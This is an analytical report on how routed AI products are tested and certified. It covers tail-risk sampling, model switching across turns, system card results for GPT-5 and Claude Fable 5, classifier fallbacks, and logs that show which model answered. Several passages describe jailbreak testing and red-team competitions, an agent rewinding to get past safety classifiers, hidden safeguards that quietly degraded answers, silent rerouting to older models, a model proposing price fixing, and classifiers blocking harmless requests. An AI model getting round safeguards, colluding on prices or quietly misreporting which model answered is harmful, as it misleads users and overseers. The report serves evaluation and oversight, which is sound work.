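Some methods find rare failures with fewer trials by testing failure-prone inputs more often than they normally occur, then giving them less weight in the result. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and Tiwari, 2026) uses this approach to distinguish models that are 99.9% reliable from models that are 99.999% reliable. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to answers instead of inputs. Its method samples answers from a deliberately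 unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference between the two versions. It can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an outside certifier may not have.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the ability to send prompts, and sometimes as few as 200 evaluations. However, Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts artificially and say that the results do not estimate how often a failure happens in real use. The method could help a certifier compare two versions of B, but it can't supply the $h$ in the formula.

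### Conversations

The symptom checker may talk to someone for ten turns, with the router choosing a model at each one. Two models over ten turns allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences, and testing every sequence to the 0.1% standard would take about three million conversations. The maker can reduce the number of sequences to 11 by designing the product so that a conversation can move only from B up to A. If an allowance can run out partway through a conversation, switches from A down to B are also possible. There are then 20 sequences if each conversation can switch at most once, in either direction.

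A certifier can also sample whole conversations without counting the sequences. If 3,000 independent conversations contain no failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.1% per conversation, however many sequences exist. But the sample will mostly contain common sequences. Sampling also requires real users or a good simulation of them, because what people type next depends on the last answer.

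The sequence matters because each model reads the earlier answers, including those another model wrote. Suppose B tells someone at turn two that their discomfort is probably heartburn. At turn five they mention an aching arm, and the router sends that message to A. A must then reply in a conversation where the assistant has already said heartburn is the probable cause.

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured how switching models partway through a conversation affects performance. For each of the 72 ordered pairs among nine models, they had one model write the early turns and the other write the last, then compared the result with the second model writing every turn. On a test of following instructions that build up over three turns, the largest gain in success rate from switching was 13 percentage points,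 when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest drop was about 8 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano. A quarter of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, compared with about one in twenty expected by chance.

Their other test asked questions about a passage of text. The last model sometimes stuck to its predecessor's answers instead of checking the passage, which it still had. This is much like the heartburn problem. Neither test measured safety, so the effect on medical advice could be larger or smaller. Two other papers also found effects from switching models. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found that, for coding agents, the value of continuing another model's work depends on the direction of the switch. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a model picks up its predecessor's style and still shows it six turns later.

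The 0.69% bound does not hold when a model inherits another model's answers from earlier in a conversation. The bound assumes a fixed mix of messages $p(x)$ and the worst model for each message. In a conversation, the router's choice of model at turn two changes what the user writes and what the next model reads at turn five, so a different router produces different inputs. For example, A might fail on 15% of urgent messages after B has suggested heartburn, which is worse than the 10% that the bound used as the worst case.

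Even if the turns in a conversation affect each other, the chance of at least one bad answer is no more than the sum of the chances at each turn. Ten turns at 0.69% each give at most a 6.9% chance. But each turn's rate has to come from real conversations that have reached that turn, including their earlier answers, and not from opening messages.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a related bound that multiplies the probabilities of staying safe at each turn. If a model has at least a 95% chance of staying safe at each turn, it has at least about a 60% chance of staying safe for ten turns. The 95% must hold in every safe state that the conversation can reach, which is hard to establish by testing. Under either bound, limiting failures to 1% of ten-turn conversations requires a failure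 rate of roughly 0.1% per turn.

The practical approach, which Khraishi and colleagues recommend, is to replay real conversations up to a certain point and have each candidate model write the next answer. For the symptom checker, the certifier could cut the logs wherever the router switched models and have both A and B continue from there.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay at OpenAI to forecast how often new models would misbehave, analysing about 1.3 million conversations. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, using conversations from an older model could put the forecasts off by a factor of up to about 2.5, so a replay estimate of 0.1% could mean a real rate of 0.25% for that reason alone. Differences between the test set-up and the live product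 caused most of the largest errors, including one forecast that was 21 times too low.

Replay also misses very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Outside certifiers also lack the maker's logs. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough for a rough check, but a certifier deciding whether a product meets a numerical limit should probably insist on the logs.

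### Choosing the limit

Someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Levy and Perl, in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), point out that no major AI framework, including the EU AI Act and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, gives a number. They propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. Tests then produce an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is within the limit. They would divide the limit among operating conditions, weighted by how often each occurs, much as the formula for $F$ weights each type of query.

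They follow the example of aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Testing alone could not establish a rate anywhere near that low for a chatbot. At the 99% confidence they suggest, a limit of one in a billion would need 4.6 billion trials without a failure, and the more conservative inequality in their method would need about $2 \times 10^{18}$. Their tools also assume that a model's confidence scores follow a bell curve after small changes to the input, and they acknowledge that this assumption often fails for language models. Setting the limit publicly and in advance is still a good idea, and it works just as well with a less ambitious limit and ordinary binomial tests.

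The certifier should compare the limit with the upper bound on the failure rate, not the best estimate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. In one of its examples, an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. If that score were a failure rate from 50 trials, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.29, and the organisation should reject the system. Zhao's example of an acceptance rule uses the upper bound. A customer-support system passes only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation, a number Zhao stresses is hypothetical. About 120 independent conversations without a serious failure would meet this limit.

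A single limit for the whole product can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the symptom checker becomes popular for trivial questions, and urgent messages fall from 5% of traffic to 1%. With the bad router, the product now fails on only 0.26% of messages, the same rate as with the good router before the change. But it still gives unsafe advice to 9.1% of people with urgent symptoms, compared with 1.9% with the good router.

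The symptom checker therefore needs a separate failure-rate limit for urgent messages, and the limit chosen affects how many messages the certifier must test. The product with the good router just meets a 2% limit, but the certifier would need about 50,000 urgent messages to have a 50% chance of showing that it does. With a 3% limit, the certifier would need only about 600 for the same chance.

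## How OpenAI and Anthropic have tested routed products

The certifier can ask the maker of the symptom checker for all of this evidence. For ChatGPT and Claude, most of the public evidence comes from system cards, documents in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published system cards for routed products, but they tested different parts of those products.

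### GPT-5: scores for the models, none for the router

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, gpt-5-main, that answered most questions, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, that worked through harder ones before answering. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and requests such as "think hard about this". When a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over, so four models could answer in ChatGPT. A "pro" setting ran gpt-5-thinking with extra computation in parallel.

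OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals from real use, such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct, so the router kept changing while the product was in use.

The safety results, however, come model by model. In one test, OpenAI took requests that its models should refuse and added known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. AI graders then judged what share of the responses were safe:

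| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.995 | 0.934 |
| Violence | 0.999 | 0.948 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.999 | 0.978 |
| Sexual content | 0.995 | 0.967 |

On non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe responses to 6.6% of the prompts and gpt-5-thinking to 0.5%. ChatGPT's own rate on these prompts could range from 0.5%, if the router sent them all to gpt-5-thinking, to 6.6%, if it sent them all to gpt-5-main. OpenAI does not report where the router sent them. The higher figure is a real possibility, since Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin found a router that sent jailbreaks to weaker models.

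The router's choice also mattered for health questions. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2%, its mini version 40.3% and gpt-5-main 25.5%. The score would therefore drop by about six points if users reached their limit for gpt-5-thinking and got the mini version instead, but by more than 20 if the router classified hard questions as easy and sent them to gpt-5-main.

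OpenAI built a two-stage monitor for dangerous biology, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a reasoning model decides whether each answer is safe to show. It ran on all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and its mini version. OpenAI's description of the monitor does not mention gpt-5-main, presumably because OpenAI considered that model too weak to add much risk. If the monitor did not cover gpt-5-main, the router also determined which biology questions the monitor screened.

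OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests for the pro setting, because it considered gpt-5-thinking's results "strong proxies". It did test the pro setting on biology, since extra computation can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already close to OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk. This approach makes sense if extra computation affects what a model can do but not how often it gives unsafe answers. That assumption is plausible, but OpenAI reports no test of it. Nazeri and colleagues' example of a model that gave harmful answers only at the higher of two randomness settings is a reason to check it.

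OpenAI says it did some testing "end-to-end directly in the final product", as part of a programme in which more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours looking for weaknesses. Two groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors, which bring in content from services such as email, and reported 47 problems, ten of them notable. This tested a system and not just a model, but it covered the connectors and their safeguards rather than the routed product as a whole.

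OpenAI also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in early trials on live traffic. It was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with the older GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These figures come from real use, but they describe only one model. The card omits the router's error rate, the share of traffic each model receives, and the failure rate of the four models working together. Without the traffic shares, an outsider cannot calculate even the flawed average from the previous section.

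### A new default model under the same name

On 3 October 2025, eight weeks after launch, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with an updated version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from 15 August. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, and the largest changes are in that area. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in conversations where a user showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% in conversations about unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

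OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model's 73% failure rate does not mean that it failed 73% of all distressed users. The improvement is still very large, and the product kept the same name. A few results got slightly worse. The share of invented answers to short factual questions rose from 0.49 to 0.52, and the extremism score fell from 0.933 to 0.925, though differences that small may be noise.

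The two mental health tests did not exist when the August model launched, and OpenAI ran them on it afterwards. A certificate based on the August system card would therefore have missed the most serious known weakness. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, so people used the new model for more than three weeks before they could read its scores.

The addendum compares two default models and gives no results for routing, although The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's router forwarded conversations with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them.

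### What became of the router

Shortly after launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Most free users' questions probably still went to the fast model, gpt-5-main, so its scores are more relevant to those users.

Four months later OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its low-cost Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* dates the announcement to 11 December 2025. GPT-5.2 Instant became the default model for these users, who had to select a reasoning model themselves. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

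The Decoder points out that free users also lost the forwarding of distressed conversations to specialist models. OpenAI justified this by saying GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety benchmarks. But the old product combined a default model with specialist models, so OpenAI would have to show that GPT-5.2 Instant alone did at least as well as the whole combination, rather than just beating the old default model.

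ChatGPT's default model kept changing. GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, and paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). By autumn, free users were moving to GPT-5.6 Luna and paying users to GPT-6.

ChatGPT now leaves most of the choice to the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a paying user picks a level of thinking. GPT-6 Sol handles the levels from "Instant" to "Extra High", and GPT-6 Astra handles "Pro". Some choices are still automatic. A setting for business customers lets ChatGPT add extra thinking to a question when the user has selected Instant. When subscribers on the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches them to an earlier-generation model, GPT-5.6, at a lower setting, medium thinking. ChatGPT also automatically moved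 users who had selected "Latest" to GPT-6.

OpenAI has mostly removed the part of GPT-5 that estimated each query's difficulty, but ChatGPT still falls back to another model when a user reaches a usage limit, and OpenAI still changes the pool of models. Testing ChatGPT is now easier in one respect, because a tester can select most of the routes by hand.

### Claude Fable 5: routing as a safeguard

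OpenAI used its router mainly to match effort to difficulty, while Anthropic built routing into Claude Fable 5 to keep dangerous capabilities away from the public. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes them as two configurations of one model. Vetted partners get Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 is available to everyone, with classifiers that screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of advanced AI.

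In the cybersecurity check, a probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic. When the probe detects something suspicious, a separate language model helps decide whether to block the conversation.

At launch, Opus 4.8 answered flagged questions instead of Fable in Anthropic's apps. Developers who use the API get a refusal by default, but they can set up a fallback. The name "Fable 5" therefore covers at least two products, one that gives a weaker answer to a flagged question and one that gives none.

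The fallbacks at launch, in under 5% of sessions, included some harmless requests, because Anthropic had deliberately tuned the classifiers to be cautious.

Anthropic decided test by test whether to run Mythos 5, which shows what the underlying model can do, or Fable 5, which is closer to what the public gets. It labels each result with the system it tested. It tested both on harmful requests, and they responded harmlessly at nearly the same rate. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% of single harmful requests and Fable 5 to 96.94%.

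The system prompt made more difference than the classifiers. With the system prompt from Anthropic's Claude.ai app, Fable 5's score rose to 98.51%. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time without the prompt and 96% with it. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 6 points, but the 38-point gap is much wider. A company that built the symptom checker on Fable 5 through the API would start without the app's prompt, and so from the 58% result, unless it wrote comparable instructions.

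Anthropic published health scores only for Mythos 5. On HealthBench Professional, which tests clinical tasks, Mythos 5 scored 66.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 56.9%. The 66.0% score is correct for the configuration tested, but people who asked Fable 5 about their health in June could not use that configuration. Because of the fallback for biology, many of them probably got answers closer to the 56.9% standard.

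### Cybersecurity with and without the safeguards

Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 with all safeguards off. In one test, the model had to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so the routed product's safety depends heavily on whether the classifiers catch such requests.

The best evidence that they do comes from ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. If the attempts were independent, three misses would put the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 1.9%, but there were ten attempts at each flaw, so the uncertainty is larger. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in this test either.

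Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on these tasks, and gave no separate scores for it. But the stronger model worked for 27 turns on average before the flag. If Opus 4.8 then took over with those turns in its context, the result could be better or worse than if it had worked alone, as with the handovers in *The Handoff Tax*. Anthropic would have to test the combination to know.

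In a chart in Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5 makes no progress on cybersecurity tasks. For this chart, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests rather than fall back to another model. The result describes the default API, so it is compatible with the description "almost identical to Opus 4.8", which applies to the apps.

Anthropic also had an AI agent try to get each model to do short hacking tasks, with up to 400 turns and the ability to rewind after a block. The agent completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8 under that model's normal safeguards. Because the agent rewound when it was blocked, the 5% presumably excludes anything Opus 4.8 would have done after a fallback. The result is good evidence that Fable's own abilities are hard to reach, but an attacker using the app might complete more than 5% of the tasks, because the app falls back to Opus 4.8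 after a block.

In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to break safeguards on Opus 4.8 that were similar to Fable 5's. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks, and only two that worked on a single task. Anthropic acknowledges that the two models' safeguards were not identical, because the probe has to be trained on each model separately. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested the final launch version and got answers to single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got several harmful steps in a row, but it could not reliably get whole tasks done.

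### Testing with the safeguards on

Anthropic's alignment assessment looks for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping with misuse. An AI investigator follows written instructions and tries to draw out this behaviour over many conversations. Anthropic ran about 2,900 investigations per model. Those for the new model all used the bare Mythos 5, and Anthropic says they do not capture the effect of the classifiers or the switching.

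To fill part of that gap, Anthropic ran a smaller set of about 440 investigations per model with the safeguards on. The investigator probed Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 behind the classifiers Anthropic was using in early June. Fable 5 could fall back to Opus 4.8 as usual, and did so in over half of its transcripts. Fable 5 seemed less open to misuse overall than Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 wrote part of many Fable 5 transcripts.

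This is the closest either company's card comes to a safety test of a routed product. The high fallback rate is useful because ordinary traffic would have used that route much less. But Anthropic used only instructions designed to elicit misuse, one investigator model and a limit of 50 actions. The test did not cover users who mean no harm but get a weaker model, such as the person with the abnormal liver test.

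A coding test gives some idea of what fallback does to quality. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where models carry out tasks by typing commands, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and in 20.9% of its trials it fell back to Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task. If each model had performed at its own average, the blend would have been

$$0.791 \times 88.0\% + 0.209 \times 82.7\% \approx 86.9\%$$

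The real score was 2.6 points lower. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 in the trials without a fallback, it scored about 70% in the trials with one, which is worse than either model's average. The tasks that trigger the classifiers may be harder, or switching models partway through may hurt performance. The gap may also be due to chance, since there were 89 tasks with a few attempts at each. Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing what Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scored on the same tasks.

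Outside testers can make their results easier to interpret by recording whether a fallback happened. Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business, and it proposed fixing prices with competitors. No fallback occurred during the test, so the proposal came from the underlying model.

### Changes after launch

Anthropic called its safety scores for Fable 5 a "point-in-time snapshot" of early June, and it had to revise the system card within two days. Fable 5 had launched with a hidden safeguard against advanced AI development. Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback and called the original choice "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

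The August retuning of the biology classifier was a larger change. The original classifier had a wide safety margin, so it blocked many requests that were very likely harmless. To narrow the margin, Anthropic described harmless uses in detail in the new rules and asked internal and external experts for comments. Fable 5 still falls back for virology, toxicology and molecular design.

The 85% drop in biology fallbacks shows that the classifier fires much less often. A certifier would also want to know how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the change. Better training can reduce false alarms without increasing misses, so the new classifier may well be as safe as the old one, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm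 this.

Fallback has since spread beyond Fable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains what happens when the classifiers flag a request to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5:

| Flagged subject | User selected Opus 5 | User selected Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Development of advanced AI | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
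| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

A conversation can be rerouted more than once. One that starts with Opus 5.5 could presumably move to Opus 5 over a toxicology question and then to Opus 4.8 over a hacking one. Opus 4.8 has its own safety checks, so it can still refuse to answer. After a switch, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. One flagged message can therefore lower the quality of many later, unrelated answers.

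The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so the same typed question may take different routes for different users. Anthropic also says it uses "account trust signals" when it tries to reduce false alarms. The route therefore depends on the account and the context as well as on the query $x$, so a tester with a new account and an empty history may see more fallbacks than an established customer would.

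### How outside evaluators score a routed product

Independent evaluators had to decide how to treat the answers Opus 4.8 wrote, depending on whether they wanted to measure Fable 5 alone or what a customer would get. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the article that reported Vals AI's two scores, describes several approaches.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, counted the fallback answers as Fable 5's own. About 8% of the tasks in its index triggered the fallback, and Fable 5 still came first with a score of 64.9. That score fairly measures the product for someone whose work resembles the tasks in the index.

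Publishing scores both with and without fallback is more informative, mainly when the scores are broken down by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 75.14% on Vals AI's overall index with fallback and 74.92% with every refusal counted as a failure, but on graduate-level science questions the same change in scoring moved it from second place to 94th.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated its results by which model did the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of those same tasks. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work in place of Fable 5. This format is the most useful for a certifier because it gives a separate result for each route. It does not isolate the effect of switching, because the tasks switched to Opus 4.8 were mostly about science and may have been easier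 or harder than the rest.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. It did not want to hand over its secret questions, because Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. An independent certifier of any hosted product could face the same problem.

Together with Anthropic's own tests, these results show how much the fallback rate depends on the questions:

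| What Fable 5 received | How often the safeguards stepped in |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use at launch | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis's index | About 8% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks |
| Investigations designed to elicit misuse | Over half of transcripts |
| ExploitBench | 99% of attempts |

The rows use different units, so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, "under 5%" would badly mislead a hospital or security company deciding whether to buy Fable 5. Each buyer needs the rate for its own queries.

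### What a test of the strongest model can establish

Both companies have focused much of their testing on their most capable model, often with its protections removed. This makes sense because a router can only choose from the models in its pool. If the strongest one cannot help someone make a weapon, the product almost certainly can't either, however badly the router or the classifiers fail, and this remains true after any later change to the router. Testing the protected product can't give this assurance, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave gpt-5-thinking a set of multi-step biology tasks, the model refused every one, but a version without refusal training did the same tasks substantially better than experienced humans.

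Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, assesses the new model partly by comparing it with Fable 5, which is more capable overall and which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This saves a lot of testing, but the conclusion depends on the earlier assessment being right. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Any judgement that relied on the earlier estimate then needed to be reviewed.

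The argument also requires the tester to know which model is strongest at the task, which is not always the largest or most expensive one. OpenAI had its models attack simulated computer networks. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five scenarios, while gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of them twice in 30 tries. With hints, the mini version was the first OpenAI model to solve the scenario that looked hardest, a break-in at an online shop. OpenAI thinks the larger model did worse because it usually produced shorter solutions. Neither result was alarming, but a company that tested only the larger model would have set its bound too low.

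The strongest model is the wrong one to test for ordinary mistakes, because its score is roughly the best that users can expect and a safety limit has to cover the worst. The jailbreak results for gpt-5-main and the health scores for Opus 4.8 are therefore more informative here than the better scores of gpt-5-thinking and Mythos 5. Testing one model also doesn't show how consistent the product is, for example whether a patient who asks the same question on two days will get the same advice.

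Anthropic's later cards come somewhat closer to testing the whole product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, states which configuration each section covers. It also has separate sections on what the safeguards catch and on the "impact of fallback behavior", which the June card handled in a few paragraphs. It still uses Mythos 5.1 to show the limits of capability and Fable 5.1 to show what the public gets.

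The symptom checker has little dangerous capability. Its certifier is worried about missed emergencies, and B is more likely than A to miss them. If the maker offered a thorough report on A, based on tests like those on Mythos 5, the certifier should also ask for the same tests on B, using the messages B receives, and then a test of the two models together.

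## Establishing which model answered

Separate tests of A and B help an investigator only if they know which model wrote a given answer. Suppose that in March someone with chest pain uses the symptom checker, is told to manage it at home, and has a heart attack that night. If A wrote the advice, the large model failed on a message it was supposed to handle. If B wrote it, the cause could be February's higher threshold, an outage or a used-up allowance. B might also be the new version from March, which the January certificate doesn't cover. Each cause needs a different fix. Retraining the router, for example, wouldn't help if the allowance had run out.

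The product has to record which model answers each message when it answers, because an investigator can't establish this later by sending the message again. Models generate text partly at random, the maker may have changed the router since, and the route may depend on the account and the earlier conversation.

### What a log should hold

Whatever logging the law requires, an investigator would need at least these records for each answer:

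| Record | What it would settle about the chest-pain answer |
|---|---|
| Time, conversation and turn number | Which earlier answers the model had read |
| Model requested, and exact version that answered | Whether B answered, and whether it was the certified B |
| Every attempt in order, including blocks and errors | Whether one model started the answer and another finished it |
| Instructions, thinking level, length limit, randomness and numerical precision | Whether the model ran with settings nobody had tested |
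| Anything that altered the prompt or the model's internal activity | Whether a hidden safeguard affected the answer |
| Versions of the router and classifiers, their thresholds and the model pool | Whether February's change was in force |
| The text the router received and its score for each model | Whether the router misjudged the message or lacked information |
| Reason for the route | Whether the cause was difficulty, a safety flag, an allowance, an outage or an earlier switch |

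*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that each response from Anthropic's API names the model that finally answered, and that a usage record lists every attempt. If a classifier blocks Fable 5 partway through an answer, Opus 4.8 can continue from the partial text, so a single answer may contain text from both models. A marker shows where the switch happened. But later turns in the same conversation may go straight to Opus 4.8 with no marker, so a developer who counts markers will undercount fallbacks. Bricken and colleagues recommend the usage record instead.

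The fallback model can also have its own length limit and run with thinking turned off, so a log needs to record the settings for each attempt. Developers have to request fallback on every call, but features such as retry buttons often build their own calls without that request. Someone who presses "retry" could then get a refusal, even though the original request would have gone to Opus 4.8.

The reason for a switch is harder to recover. When the API blocks a request outright, the response usually includes a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. In the guide's example of a successful fallback, that field is empty and the marker contains only the two models' names. A developer who needs the category could presumably run the fallback in their own software, where the block arrives as a separate response before the retry. The examples also omit the classifier's version and score, so a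 log built from them could not show whether a retuned classifier had changed the route.

### What companies disclose

Claude's apps display a notice explaining each switch and a label naming the model that answered. Users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation until they decide what to do. Anthropic notes that when the API refuses a flagged request, the response still carries code 200, the web's standard code for success. A company that monitors only for error codes could therefore miss the refusals.

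OpenAI began switching models in its coding product, Codex, before it had notices of the switch in place. It released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a precaution the company took because it could not rule out that the model could automate serious attacks. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, warned that automated monitors might affect developers doing legitimate security work.

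A week later, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging, found that the response's model field read "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", an older model, and posted the log in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News. The rerouting later returned, even though the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted a company statement that it planned to notify users of the rerouting. OpenAI's launch pages confirm that the monitors exist, but the evidence for the unannounced switch comes from the log and this quoted statement.

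The notices had arrived by late April. According to OpenAI's documentation, cited in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), both a notice in the product and the model field showed the switch, and repeated flags could reroute everything a user sent. One user reported a flag while reorganising the code of an ordinary user interface. Before the notices, anyone who tested Codex without checking the model field could have published GPT-5.2's results as GPT-5.3-Codex's.

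OpenAI now leaves more of the decision to the user. In Codex, it tells users when a request needs extra safety checks and offers a retry with a faster model that may be less capable. In the API, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a flagged customer gets an error with the code "cyber_policy" instead of another model's answer. The same page says that for customers with approved cybersecurity access, the model behind an alias (a general name such as "latest") can change and depends on their access. A log must therefore include the exact version that answered, because two customers can request the same name and get different models.

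Even knowing the exact model version would not have revealed Fable 5's original hidden safeguard against advanced AI development, because the same model still answered. According to the system card, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective on subjects such as the design of training systems or AI chips. The company's methods included changing the prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and adding a small set of extra weights.

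Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If that share refers to requests, an outsider would need to send about 10,000 requests sampled at random from ordinary traffic for a 95% chance of including an affected one, and would then have to recognise that the answer was worse than usual. Anthropic switched to a visible fallback after strong objections from researchers.

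### Testing the model from outside

An outsider without logs can try to identify a model from its answers. Most research on this concerns resellers, which offer access to other companies' models and could save money by secretly substituting cheaper ones. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually knew their family and developer but gave their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. Models also often claimed another identity when instructed to. Benchmarks were little better at exposing quantised models, which store their weights with less precision to save computing, because the quantised models scored almost the same as the originals.

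A more sensitive method compares many answers from the product with many from a trusted copy of the claimed model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For each prompt,

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

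Here $y_P$ and $y'_P$ are two answers from the trusted copy, $y_Q$ and $y'_Q$ are two from the product, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose pairs of answers from the trusted copy match at 20 positions on average, pairs from the product at 22, and pairs with one answer from each at 15. The MMD is then $20 + 22 - 2 \times 15 = 12$. If the product and the trusted copy were identical, all three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero.

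To find out whether an MMD of 12 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value of at least 12.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% for changes such as quantisation and hidden watermarks. It detected a completely different model every time, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family. In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. A flag shows that the answers differ from those of Meta's published model, but the cause could be quantisation or different settings rather than another model.

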